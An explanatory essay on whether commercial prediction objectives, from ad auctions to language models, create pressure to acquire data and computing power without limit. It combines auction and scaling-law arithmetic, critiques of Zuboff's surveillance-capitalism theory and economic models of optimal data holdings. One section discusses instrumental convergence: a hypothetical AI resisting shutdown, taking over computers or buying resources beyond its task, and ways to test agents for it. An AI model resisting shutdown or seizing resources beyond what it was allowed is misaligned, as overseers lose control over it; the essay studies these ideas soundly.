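# Do commercial prediction objectives create pressure to acquire data and computing power without limit?

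## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many internet companies earn money from predictions. A search engine predicts which ad a person will click, an online shop predicts what a customer will buy next, and the language model inside a chatbot predicts the next word of a text. Each of these companies has a prediction objective, meaning a goal or training target that rewards more accurate predictions. More data and computing power make predictions more accurate, and companies in all three businesses have gathered a great deal of both. One explanation is that the objective itself drives companies to gather them, since a company that profits from accuracy can always use more. The other possibility is that the gains in accuracy run out, or stop being worth the price, well before a company has acquired all the data and computing power it could.

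### An ad auction

Search advertising shows how accurate predictions earn money. When someone types a query, the search engine holds an auction among the advertisers whose keywords match it, each of whom has bid an amount per click. The search engine earns money only when someone clicks, so the highest bid is not always the most valuable. According to *Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009), the major search engines ranked ads by the bid times the predicted click-through rate, which is the chance that a person who sees the ad will click it. For each click, a winning advertiser paid the lowest price that would have kept its position. If *b* is the bid, *e* is the predicted click-through rate, and the subscripts give the ad's position, the advertiser in position 1 paid *b*₂*e*₂/*e*₁ per click.

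Suppose a results page has room for one ad, and a hotel and a hostel both want it. The hotel bids $4 a click and the hostel $2. The true click rates are 1 in 100 searchers for the hotel's ad and 3 in 100 for the hostel's. A search engine with too little data to tell the ads apart estimates 2 in 100 for both. The hotel then scores $0.08 against the hostel's $0.04, wins the place, and pays $2 a click. A thousand page views bring ten clicks and $20. If the search engine knows the true rates, the hotel scores $0.04 and the hostel $0.06, so the hostel wins and pays about $1.33 a click. A thousand page views then bring thirty clicks and $40. The better forecast doubles the revenue from the same page, searchers and bids.

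A more accurate forecast can also reduce revenue. If the true rates are swapped, so that the hotel's ad draws 3 clicks in 100 and the hostel's draws 1, the hotel wins under either forecast. With the poor forecast it pays $2 for each of 30 clicks, and the search engine earns $60. With the accurate one the hostel is a weak rival, so the price drops to 67 cents and the search engine earns only $20. According to *Position Auctions with Externalities and Brand Effects* (2014), a more accurate forecast typically raises revenue by putting better ads in the best places, but in many auctions the order stays the same and only the prices change. The loss is smaller with more bidders, because the runner-up is then usually strong too. Accuracy may also raise later revenue, because people who have good experiences with ads will probably click more of them in future, as Varian points out. The commercial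 case for accuracy therefore depends on average revenue over a very large number of auctions.

Today's auctions consider more factors. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six, including the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, minimum thresholds and the context of the search. The expected click-through rate is one component of quality. An advertiser can still win a higher position with a lower bid, according to Google's *The ad auction*. The approach has also spread to AI assistants, the conversational products that answer requests and may act for their users. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a system that picks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. An earlier version of that page called the mechanism a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The search company GoTo ranked ads by bid alone when it introduced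 such auctions in 1998. Under that rule, a click forecast would have had no effect on which ad appeared.

### How data and computing power improve a prediction

More records make estimates more precise and reveal patterns that a smaller collection misses. An ad with a true click rate of 3 in 100 could easily get one click or five in its first hundred showings, but after a hundred thousand showings the count will be close to three thousand. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use probability to model how more records reveal new patterns. If a pattern occurs in a fraction *q* of records, the chance of meeting it at least once in *D* independent records is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*D*. A pattern that occurs once in a thousand records has a 63% chance of turning up in the first thousand and is almost certain to turn up in the first ten thousand. A pattern that occurs once in a million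 needs about a thousand times as many records to have the same chances. Common patterns therefore turn up early, and most later records repeat what the company already knows.

Computing power works through the size of the model. A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a model with more parameters can draw finer distinctions, for instance between someone who wants a bed tonight and someone planning a holiday. Training adjusts the parameters on each piece of data, so the amount of computation grows with the product of the two. For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses the approximation of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It also gives a formula for the model's error:

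*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. *E* is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A scaling law is a fitted formula like this one that relates error to model size, data and computing power. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this formula as still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining.

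According to the formula, if a model stays the same size while its data grows without limit, its error falls only to *E* + *A*/*N*^α. More data would then help only a bigger model. A company with plenty of either data or computing power therefore has a reason to acquire more of the other. A plateau in one may only mean that the other has become the bottleneck.

"More data" can mean records of more people, longer histories of the same people, or more facts about each person, such as their location. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the payment app Alipay, distinguishes the first two from each other and from larger models. One kind of data may be worthless to a company while another is still valuable. For example, a tenth year of one customer's purchases may add nothing when a first year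 of another customer's would still help.

### Learning curves, and what it means for gains to run out

A learning curve plots how well a system predicts new cases against the number of examples it learned from. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review the formulas that researchers have fitted to such curves. A common one gives the error as *an*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *n* is the number of examples, *a* and *b* set how far and how fast the error falls, and *c* is the level below which it cannot fall. The table applies this formula to an imaginary shop that predicts which of two products a customer will choose, with *a* = 128, *b* = 0.301 and *c* = 10.

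| Records | Wrong predictions per 100 | Improvement on the row above | Improvement per extra 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 18 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 4 | 0.044 |
| 1 million | 12 | 2 | 0.0022 |
| 10 million | 11 | 1 | 0.00011 |
| 100 million | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.0000056 |

The last column is the marginal return, the gain from one more unit (here, a batch of a thousand records). It falls twentyfold from each row to the next. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit still adds something, but less than the one before. Saturation is the point at which further units add nothing measurable, and under this formula the shop never strictly reaches it. The shop could go on halving the gap between its error and the floor indefinitely, but each halving would take ten times as many records. In general, halving the gap multiplies the data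 needed by 2^(1/*b*), as Zhao and Ren show, so with *b* = 0.1 each halving would take about a thousand times as much data.

In practice, saturation depends on what the shop can measure. If its tests cannot detect an improvement smaller than half a point, the curve has saturated by the bottom row, since the next tenfold increase would bring only a quarter of a point. A shop with more customers and finer tests would see the curve still falling. Saturation also depends on the choice of measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores on a multiple-choice test can stop rising while the underlying prediction loss still improves. The scale of the graph matters too. With the number of records on a linear axis, the curve in the table looks like a steep drop followed by a flat line, and Viering and Loog warn that such a plot can hide small but real gains.

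*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that estimates of a curve's floor are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten. Some curves also differ in shape from the one in the table. They follow an exponential formula, in which each batch of the same size removes the same fraction of the remaining excess error, so the gains become negligible much sooner. Viering and Loog also discuss cases in which more data makes predictions worse. A claim that returns to data never end, or that they end soon, therefore has to be based on measurements of the particular curve.

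### Three tests for pressure without limit

To say that a prediction objective creates real pressure toward unbounded acquisition is to say several things at once. Three questions pull them apart.

1. Does one more unit of data or computing power still have value?
2. Do companies in fact keep acquiring it?
3. When they stop, does the objective stop them, or does a cost, a law or a physical limit?

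A learning curve only partly determines what an improvement in prediction is worth to a company, because the revenue it brings also depends on the company's size. An improvement that adds one cent of revenue per thousand page views is worth $10 to a site with a million views and $10 million to a platform with a trillion. The site can therefore be sensible to stop at a point on the curve where the platform would be foolish to stop. Data may also have value unrelated to accuracy, for example because holding it keeps it from a competitor, but that motive for acquiring data does not come from the prediction objective.

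A company may fail to collect valuable records because nobody has found a way to get them, and may keep worthless ones because storage is cheap and deleting them takes effort. Records also lose predictive value as the world changes, which is known as data depreciation, so a company may have to collect every day just to maintain the predictive value of its stock. Constant collection therefore does not prove accumulation. Better signs are a growing stock, new kinds of record and new sources.

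The hardest of the three questions is what stops a company from acquiring more. An objective can itself end acquisition in two ways. It can set a fixed target, such as "get the click rate right to within one in a thousand", and need nothing more once the target is met. Or returns can saturate, so that more data no longer serves the objective. "Maximize revenue" contains no target, so only saturation could end acquisition. If returns never saturate, accumulation is open-ended, meaning that only a cost, a law or a physical limit stops it. A company with an open-ended objective may still own very little data if data is very expensive.

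The objective "maximize profit" complicates this distinction because profit already subtracts the cost of the data, so the objective itself implies a best amount to hold. It still makes sense to count this as a stop by cost, because that amount changes with prices. If storage or chips become cheaper, the same company with the same objective has a reason to buy more. With saturation, it would have no reason to buy more even if the data were free.

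### The company, the training process and the AI system

The pressure could act on any of three things. One is a company, whose managers decide what to record, what to buy and how many data centres to build. The claim that an "extraction imperative" governs prediction businesses is about companies.

The training process is an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on data engineers supply. More data might reduce the error further, but an ordinary training algorithm cannot collect data or rent chips. The shape of the learning curve leads to acquisition only when a person looks at it and decides to spend money on more data or computing power.

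The deployed AI system is what comes out of training and runs in a product. In the hotel auction, it is a click predictor that takes in a query and an ad and returns a number such as 0.03, and it cannot acquire anything. An AI agent that browses the web, spends money and runs programs can acquire resources, but whether it would take more than its task requires has to be tested. The instrumental convergence thesis applies to such agents. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources.

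Evidence about what a company seeks does not automatically apply to what its AI systems seek, or vice versa. A company may collect data for decades while every model it deploys only predicts click rates. An agent may seize computing power in a test even though its maker has a modest budget and never trained it on revenue. The two are connected, because companies choose training targets and training shapes how a system behaves. But to infer "its assistant seeks resources" from "this company maximizes revenue", one would have to show that the company trained the assistant on revenue or something close to it, and that the training produced a general tendency rather than a habit confined to the training tasks.

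### What each kind of evidence can show

We can work out by argument what follows from an objective, for instance that "maximize revenue" sets no amount that counts as enough, but not how much a real company gains from more data or computing power. Economists can use models that include costs and competitors to calculate when a company would stop acquiring more, but the answer depends heavily on the gains they assume. Company records are better evidence of conduct. They show what a company collected or bought, and sometimes what its managers said about why, though the reasons managers give to investors or a court may not be their real ones.

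Measurements in working systems come closest to measuring the marginal return directly. Each covers one product over the range of data the company already had, and the relationship may change outside that range. Experiments that withhold data, and laws that restrict it across a whole market, give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they usually remove a lot of data at once. Losing all records of what people did on other sites could cost an advertising platform a great deal even if one more such record would be worth almost nothing to it.

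Spending on computing power shows how much companies acquire, but they use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' requests. Spending can therefore rise with the number of customers even when further training brings little benefit. The most direct evidence about deployed systems comes from tests of AI agents, and its value depends on how closely the tests resemble the work people give those agents.

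## Arguments that profit from prediction has no stopping point

The best-known argument that prediction businesses cannot stop collecting data comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School. Zuboff calls such businesses "surveillance capitalism", with Google and Facebook as the main examples. In the theory of artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue more generally that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources. None of these writers measured the value of an additional record, so their conclusions depend on whether their premises are true.

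### From search logs to shaping behaviour

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, starts with the traces people leave when they use a search engine, such as their spelling, location and click patterns. In Google's early years, engineers used these traces only to improve the search results, so everything of value that users gave up came back to them as a better service, and the company had nothing left over to sell. Then, under pressure from its investors, Google began to use the same logs to match ads to people. Zuboff calls data beyond what the service needs "behavioral surplus".

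A company turns this surplus into "prediction products", which are calculations of what people will do, and sells them to other businesses. In Project Syndicate, Zuboff describes Google's click-through rate as the first such product to succeed worldwide. On this account, users supply the raw material rather than being the customers or the product, and advertisers buy what the company makes from it. A company that collects data only to improve a service has some reason to stop when its users no longer notice the difference, but their satisfaction no longer sets the limit once the company sells forecasts to someone else.

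Zuboff argues that two pressures follow. The "extraction imperative" is the need for more data, because predictions improve with volume and a company that gathers less than its rivals will fall behind. The "prediction imperative" is the need for different kinds of data once volume is no longer enough. Companies then look to the physical world and to more intimate parts of a person's life, such as tone of voice or mood. Zuboff's examples include Amazon's agreement to put Echo speakers in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort.

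The last stage is to change what people do. Zuboff argues that companies can predict an action most reliably when they have helped to cause it. In the mobile game Pokémon Go, businesses paid for the game to lead players to their premises. In *Surveil and Predict*, a review of Zuboff's book, Broca (2019) notes that these sponsors paid per visit, just as Google's advertisers pay per click.

Zuboff thinks companies compete on how close their predictions come to certainty. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she writes that the quality of a prediction product is "a function of its approximation to certainty". No company ever becomes certain of what people will do, so a rival can always do better and the competition never ends. If buyers were content with forecasts that were right nine times in ten, the competition would end once every company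 reached that accuracy.

This premise assumes that someone will always pay for a more accurate forecast and that more data will always provide one. Zuboff has good evidence for the first claim. The chapter quotes researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing, who wrote in 2017 that even a 0.1% improvement in accuracy would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. But the gain they reported came from a better model, which used neural networks in a new way, so a company in their position might do better to hire more engineers than to collect more records.

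The evidence that more data always helps is much weaker. Zuboff writes that machine intelligence "reaches its full potential for quality only as it approximates totality". Even if that is true, the last nine-tenths of the data may add very little, as they did for the imaginary shop in the previous section. Zuboff also writes that charging advertisers by the click created "an ever-escalating incentive" to gather surplus. But when a learning curve has diminishing returns, the incentive to gather more data shrinks, even if it never disappears, unless the business grows fast enough to make up for it.

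Zuboff has an answer to diminishing returns, though she doesn't use that term. When more of the same data stops helping, companies turn to new kinds of data, and then to changing the behaviour they want to predict. A learning curve levels off before error reaches zero, partly because people are hard to predict. Steering people towards a particular restaurant makes them easier to predict, which reduces the remaining error. Her theory is therefore compatible with a flat learning curve for one kind of data.

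Steering people may not require an ever-larger stock of records. One of Zuboff's examples is an app that shows a "buy" button at the end of a run, when the runner feels good. The app must detect the end of the run, but ten years of earlier records may add little. The final stage of the theory may therefore explain constant monitoring better than the accumulation of data.

Zuboff claims that accumulation is open-ended, but she thinks it can be stopped. She describes surveillance capitalism as a human invention that democratic governments could restrict or even outlaw.

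### Profit, monopoly and the sales pitch

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks a simpler theory explains the same facts. In a 2019 essay, which cristobalrn (2021) summarises in Spanish in *Capitalism’s new clothes*, he accuses Zuboff of circular reasoning for claiming that companies practise surveillance capitalism because its imperatives require it. He argues instead that technology companies, like all companies, try to secure long-term profits. They do this by outgrowing their competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence, and they collect data where it helps.

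Morozov cites companies that fit Zuboff's categories badly. Amazon uses the same Kindle data to recommend books, which improves a service, and to show ads, which exploits a surplus. Uber does not depend on advertising revenue, and investors kept funding it while it lost billions of dollars a year. Morozov finds it implausible that they did so for the data, since the obvious motive was to beat Uber's competitors and make money later.

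This criticism succeeds against the idea that data collection has a momentum of its own. It does not give the company as a whole a stopping point, because no amount of profit counts as enough either. But if data is one of several means to profit, a company will lose interest in it when another means pays better. Morozov points out that the main business of the digital economy could shift from targeted ads to cloud computing or AI. The two theories predict different conduct only once data stops being profitable.

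The writer and activist Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm but blames monopoly. In a summary of his short book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that companies have used data to build a "mind-control ray". He argues that if a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they use no other search engine. Companies also control their customers through lock-in, for instance by deciding which apps a phone can run. On this view, a company may profit because its customers lack alternatives rather than because its forecasts are accurate.

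Zuboff argues, according to Hafermalz (2021) in *Book Review*, that breaking up the big companies would only produce more surveillance capitalists. That follows if competition drives data collection. But it seems to conflict with Zuboff's claim that Google's data soon eliminated all serious competitors to its search engine, since a company without serious competitors should feel less need to keep improving its forecasts. Zuboff could reply that Google still competes with Facebook and others for advertisers' money. The argument alone cannot settle whether more competition increases or reduces data collection, which requires economic models and historical evidence.

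Several critics also doubt that the predictions are as powerful as Zuboff believes. Hafermalz acknowledges the scale of Zuboff's research, which included interviews with 52 data scientists from 19 companies, but finds that most of the book relies on secondary material. Some of its claims come from vendors' publicity, and Hafermalz wished for a computer scientist's notes on them. Broca similarly criticizes Zuboff's use of Alex Pentland, an MIT researcher who co-founded a company that boasted it could "explain and predict any sort of human behavior". Broca points out that start-ups have good reason to promise too much because they have to attract investors. In the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *A Better Internet Requires Ending the Monopolies*, Doctorow likewise urges people to stop believing the industry's sales pitch.

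Some of Zuboff's own evidence supports the critics. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that the company's technology could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". Influencing five percent of people could be worth a lot of money to the chain, but it falls far short of the "guaranteed outcomes" that Zuboff takes to be the industry's goal.

However, companies may keep acquiring data even if claims about how well prediction works are exaggerated. A company with poor forecasts has plenty of room to improve them, and managers who believe the claims may go on buying data that doesn't help. The critics show that Zuboff has not established how well the predictions work, but they do not show that companies will stop trying to improve them.

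### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached a similar conclusion without referring to competitors or advertisers. Omohundro argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason, if it is capable enough, to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would win no more games once it was off. It also has a reason to take over other computers, because it would play better with them. Omohundro expects such tendencies to appear in advanced systems unless designers deliberately counteract them.

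Bostrom (2012) turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to share certain means to their goals, including acquiring resources, surviving, preserving their present goals and becoming more capable. Even an agent that isn't greedy would seek resources if it recognized that they help it achieve its goals.

The argument that an agent will seek data and computing power without limit depends on three conditions, even if the agent can plan and act. A prediction objective seems like an ideal case for the argument because both resources can improve forecasts.

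The agent must have a goal that it never fully satisfies. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason why even a fixed target, such as a set level of accuracy, might meet this condition. An agent with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check. This argument resembles Zuboff's premise that companies compete for a certainty they never reach, and it has a similar weakness. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, so the agent will continue only if it doesn't value the resources for anything else.

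The argument also requires that more resources would still help the agent reach its goal. An agent that predicts the tosses of a fair coin needs only to learn that the coin is fair. After that, no realistic amount of data about past tosses will make it right more than half the time. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more extreme exception, an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

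Finally, acquiring the resources must do more to advance the agent's goal than to hinder it. An agent with an hour to produce a forecast may well produce a worse one if it spends fifty minutes getting access to a faster computer, because it then has only ten minutes to use it. Taking computing power without permission can also set the agent back, because it risks a shutdown.

Some philosophers doubt that the thesis holds even for goals in general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would choose to acquire resources.

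Defenders of the thesis reply that Gallow's models include no action that resembles acquiring resources. Agents acquire resources to be in a better position later, and a bias towards having more choices later is already most of what the thesis requires. This reply is more persuasive for money and computing power, which serve many purposes, than for data. A shop's records of what its customers clicked are useful for predicting clicks, but an agent with some other goal would want them only if it could sell them or use them as leverage. Instrumental convergence therefore supports a general pressure towards computing power better than it supports one towards data.

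In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Often we cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it the most power until we know its goals. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

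Nathaniel Sharadin's objection, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, which the argument doesn't explain. Philosophers have explained promotion as raising the probability of success, and also in terms of "fit". Sharadin argues that neither explanation supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions.

These objections matter most when nobody knows what an agent's goals will be. A prediction business has a known objective, and we do not need a theorem about random desires to see that computing power can serve it. But we do not know how much more computing power would still help, or at what price.

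### Are companies already maximizers?

Two science fiction writers have connected the arguments about companies with those about AI. In the 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow AIs. Companies may set out to make cars, beer or insurance policies, but they all need revenue to survive, so they converge on making money. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang argued that technology entrepreneurs who fear an AI that pursues one goal at any cost are imagining something that behaves like their own companies. Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but Chiang thinks corporations lack this kind of insight.

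The comparison shows that instrumental convergence does not require futuristic technology, but companies face limits that an AI system may not share.

Companies and AI agents differ most clearly in their budgets. A company pays for its data and chips, which reduces the profit it is trying to make. An AI agent may also have a budget, but someone has to impose it. If a company rewards an agent only for accurate forecasts and gives it a credit card, spending doesn't count against the agent's goal, so it can keep buying until the card reaches its limit. The company would have stopped when the next purchase cost more than it earned, but the agent has no such reason to stop unless its objective includes the cost.

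Owners can limit both companies and AI systems, up to a point. Shareholders may prefer a dividend to another data centre, but they can also demand faster growth, as Google's early investors did when they threatened to withdraw their support. An AI system normally belongs to a company, which can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. Omohundro worries that a sufficiently capable agent would have reasons to resist all three.

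Companies also have rivals, who bid up the price of chips and take customers. AI agents would have rivals too if many of them wanted the same resources. Bostrom's most extreme scenarios involve a single AI system that has become too powerful for anyone to oppose, and no company has ever been in that position.

A court can fine a company and sometimes imprison its managers, but it can act on an AI system only through the people and companies that build or use it. The threat of a fine will affect an AI agent's choices only if the agent's training or instructions make it take the threat into account.

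Chiang's comparison also leaves out the people inside a company. Employees can object, resign or talk to journalists, and founders can have scruples too. Google's founders publicly criticised search engines funded by advertising before they built one. Their scruples delayed Google's adoption of advertising but did not prevent it. An AI system has no employees, so any similar restraint would have to come from its training.

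### What could count against each argument

Zuboff's theory implies that a prediction company will keep looking for new kinds of data after its existing kinds have stopped improving its forecasts, and that the new kinds will earn money. Evidence against the theory would include a platform that tested a cheap, legal source of data, found that it added nothing and stopped collecting it, or an advertising business that lost a major source of data but kept nearly all its revenue. A company that cut back its data collection after a new law or a public outcry would not count against the theory, since Zuboff expects restraint to come from outside the company.

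If Morozov is right, a company will cut its spending on data when another line of business offers a better return, even if more data would still improve its forecasts. If it passed up better investments for years to keep spending on data, his explanation based on ordinary profit-seeking would look weak. Doctorow's argument implies that a dominant company could lose much of its advantage in prediction and still keep most of its customers and profits.

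Testing instrumental convergence requires an agent that could get more resources with little downside and would do better with them. If capable agents with many different goals regularly took only what their tasks required under those conditions, that would count against the thesis. Restraint would be much weaker evidence if extra computing power could not have improved the agent's result. Omohundro's qualification about designers makes the test harder, because training might have removed the tendency to acquire resources. Researchers would need to compare agents with and without training in restraint, and to vary whether extra resources help.

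## Economic models of how much data a company will acquire

Economists model how much data a company would buy at a given price, which neither Zuboff's theory nor instrumental convergence predicts. They compare what one more record earns with what it costs. A company that maximizes profit keeps buying until the two are equal. The models show how strongly the amount depends on the learning curve, the price of data and how much revenue the predictions affect.

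### The ceiling on the value of information

Data used for prediction can't be worth more to a company than perfect predictions would be. With a thousand records, the imaginary shop with the learning curve made 26 wrong predictions per 100 customers. If each mistake costs the shop a dollar, perfect prediction would save it another $26 per 100 customers. But the shop's error could never fall below 10 in 100, so more data could save it at most $16 per 100 customers.

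In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) apply the same two limits to a whole economy. Forecast errors cannot fall below zero, and some future events cannot be forecast from anything observable today. Data alone could sustain economic growth forever only if perfect foresight made infinite output possible and the future could be predicted perfectly from data that companies can observe. Farboodi and Veldkamp fitted their model to US figures, using public companies' sales forecasts to estimate how much companies know. They calculated that infinite data would have raised GDP by almost 30% in 2003 but by only 12% in 2018, because companies had already made part of the gain. These estimates are for an average company forecasting its sales, and an advertising platform could be closer to or further from the most it can gain from data.

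Research and development is an exception. If a company uses data to decide which improvements to attempt, and each improvement permanently raises the quality of its product, the gains from good forecasts add up from year to year. The ceiling then limits the gain in any one year but not the total. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore recommend measuring data used for research separately from data used to run a business.

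### The most profitable amount of data

Suppose a company would earn *R* a year with the best possible predictions, and that prediction errors cost it a share *an*^(−*b*) of that revenue, where *n* is the amount of data. This is the learning curve from the first section with lost revenue in place of wrong predictions. If each unit of data costs *c*, the company's profit before its other costs is

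profit = *R*(1 − *an*^(−*b*)) − *cn*

One more unit of data raises revenue by about *abRn*^(−*b*−1), which shrinks as *n* grows. The company gains by buying more as long as this amount exceeds *c*. Profit is highest where the two are equal, which gives

*n* = (*abR*/*c*)^(1/(1+*b*))

Suppose a company has $1 billion of revenue at stake, *a* and *b* both equal 0.5, and data costs $250 per million records. With *n* measured in millions of records, *abR*/*c* is one million, and raising that to the power 2/3 gives 10,000. The company should therefore hold 10 billion records, which would cost $2.5 million.

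| Records | Revenue lost to errors | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $50 million | $0.025 million | $50.0 million |
| 1 billion | $15.8 million | $0.25 million | $16.1 million |
| 10 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 100 billion | $1.6 million | $25 million | $26.6 million |
| 1 trillion | $0.5 million | $250 million | $250.5 million |

The company stops acquiring data well before more data would stop reducing its prediction errors. With 10 billion records, it still loses $5 million a year to those errors. Halving that loss would require four times as many records, so the company would spend another $7.5 million to save $2.5 million.

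The formula also implies that the best amount to spend on data is *b* times the revenue still lost to errors, which here is half of $5 million, or $2.5 million. A company whose errors cost it very little therefore cannot justify a large data budget, however large its revenue.

### Richer companies and cheaper data

If the revenue at stake rises tenfold, to $10 billion, the best amount of data rises about 4.6 times, to 46 billion records. Spending on data also rises 4.6 times, to $11.6 million, but falls from 0.25% to 0.12% of revenue. If revenue stays at $1 billion and data becomes a thousand times cheaper, the company should hold a hundred times as many records, or one trillion, and its spending falls to a tenth, or $250,000.

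These results depend on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of revenue. If that amount is $23 million, one more unit of data brings in $10 million divided by *n*. The company buys data until this equals the unit cost *c*, so its total spending, *cn*, is $10 million whatever the price of data. A company with ten times the revenue at stake would spend ten times as much, so spending stays a fixed share of revenue. Logarithmic returns cannot continue forever, because revenue would eventually pass the ceiling, but they can fit a long stretch of a curve. A power law with a small *b* behaves in nearly the same way.

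Returns can also diminish much faster. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) studied someone who buys independent observations before choosing among a limited number of actions. They proved that once the sample is large, each further observation removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining gap to perfect information. If that fraction is 1%, a thousandfold fall in price leads the buyer to add about 690 observations, whether the original sample was 1,000 or 10,000. They also found that when observations are cheap, people buy fewer of them if each one is more informative, because a smaller sample is enough.

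The table shows how a company would respond to a thousandfold fall in the price of data under each kind of returns.

| How returns diminish | Amount of data | Spending on data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | Rises by a fixed number of observations | Falls almost as far as the price |
| Power law, *b* = 0.5 | 100 times as much | One tenth |
| Power law, *b* = 0.1 | About 530 times as much | About half |
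| Logarithmically | 1,000 times as much | Unchanged |

Moscarini and Smith's result suits a company that has to settle one question, such as which of two page designs sells more. A search engine has millions of questions, many of them about rare queries. Even if its error on each one falls exponentially, there are always rarer ones that it has hardly begun to learn about, so its total error can fall much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, fitted power laws to published results on image recognition and obtained values of *b* between 0.033 and 0.143, which are close to the logarithmic case.

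In Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, output rises with data without limit, roughly in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.06. Even so, the value of data remains a constant share of GDP, just under 5% with their main settings. The constant share follows from the model, but the 5% figure is an assumption, because they chose those settings partly from a guess that the share is no higher than that.

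A company's stock of data can therefore grow without end while the share of its resources it spends on data stays the same or shrinks. If a company holds a hundred times as many records as it did a decade ago, the pressure from its objective may not have grown, since cheaper storage could explain the whole increase. To find out whether data is taking up a larger share of the company's resources, we would need to know what it spends.

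### Maximizing revenue instead of profit

Unlike profit, revenue, *R*(1 − *an*^(−*b*)), has no maximum. It rises with every additional record and approaches *R* but never reaches it, so a company that cared only about revenue would keep buying data until it ran out of money.

If the company in the example had a data budget of $100 million and maximized revenue, it would buy 400 billion records, forty times the most profitable amount. The extra $97.5 million spent would bring in only $4.2 million. The company would stop there because it had used up its budget, and with twice the budget it would buy twice as many records, even though almost no revenue would be left to recover.

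Morozov's point about profit applies to revenue too. If the company can use the same budget for other things, it will spend little on data once engineers or marketing would add more revenue per extra dollar than data would.

Even in a company that maximizes profit, employees can have an incentive to maximize revenue instead. For example, an advertising team might earn bonuses for higher click revenue while another department pays for storage. Data is then free to the team, so the team has no reason to delete anything that might improve a forecast even slightly. Charging the team for storage would give it a reason to stop adding data once the storage cost exceeded the added revenue.

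The two objectives also lead to the same behaviour when data is free to the company. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, point out that most business data is a by-product of sales, so companies need no extra incentive to produce it. A shop, for example, has to record what it sold anyway. If keeping the records costs nothing, a profit-maximizing shop will keep them even if they are almost worthless, and the number of sales will limit how much data it collects. In practice, storing, organizing and protecting the records costs money even when collecting them does not.

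### When a company has very little data

The formula assumes that the first records are the most valuable, which isn't always true. Suppose a café's app estimates a 70% chance that a customer prefers tea to coffee, and therefore offers tea. Data that lowers the estimate to 65% is worth nothing, because the app still offers tea. Data becomes valuable only when there is enough of it to push some estimates below 50%.

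The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this problem in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, explain that if the first small amount of information adds nothing but a larger amount is useful, returns must increase somewhere in between. A company in this position may do best to gather either a lot of data or none. The formula alone can therefore give the wrong amount, so the company also has to check that this amount is more profitable than having no data.

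Whether the problem arises depends on the form the information takes. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that information never has increasing returns if the decision-maker gets each amount in its most useful form. For example, the café could ask one customer in a hundred what they prefer, instead of getting a faint clue about every customer. That gives it 1% of the value of asking everyone, so the first answers are worth as much as the later ones. But if small amounts of information always come in their least useful form, the first of them are worthless for almost any initial belief.

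Returns can also increase because of a data feedback loop, in which more data improves a product, the better product attracts more users, and those users supply more data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, this loop can outweigh diminishing returns while a company has little data. A new company makes a poor product, sells little of it and so learns slowly. If it gets past this stage, its stock of knowledge grows faster and faster until diminishing returns outweigh the loop and growth levels off.

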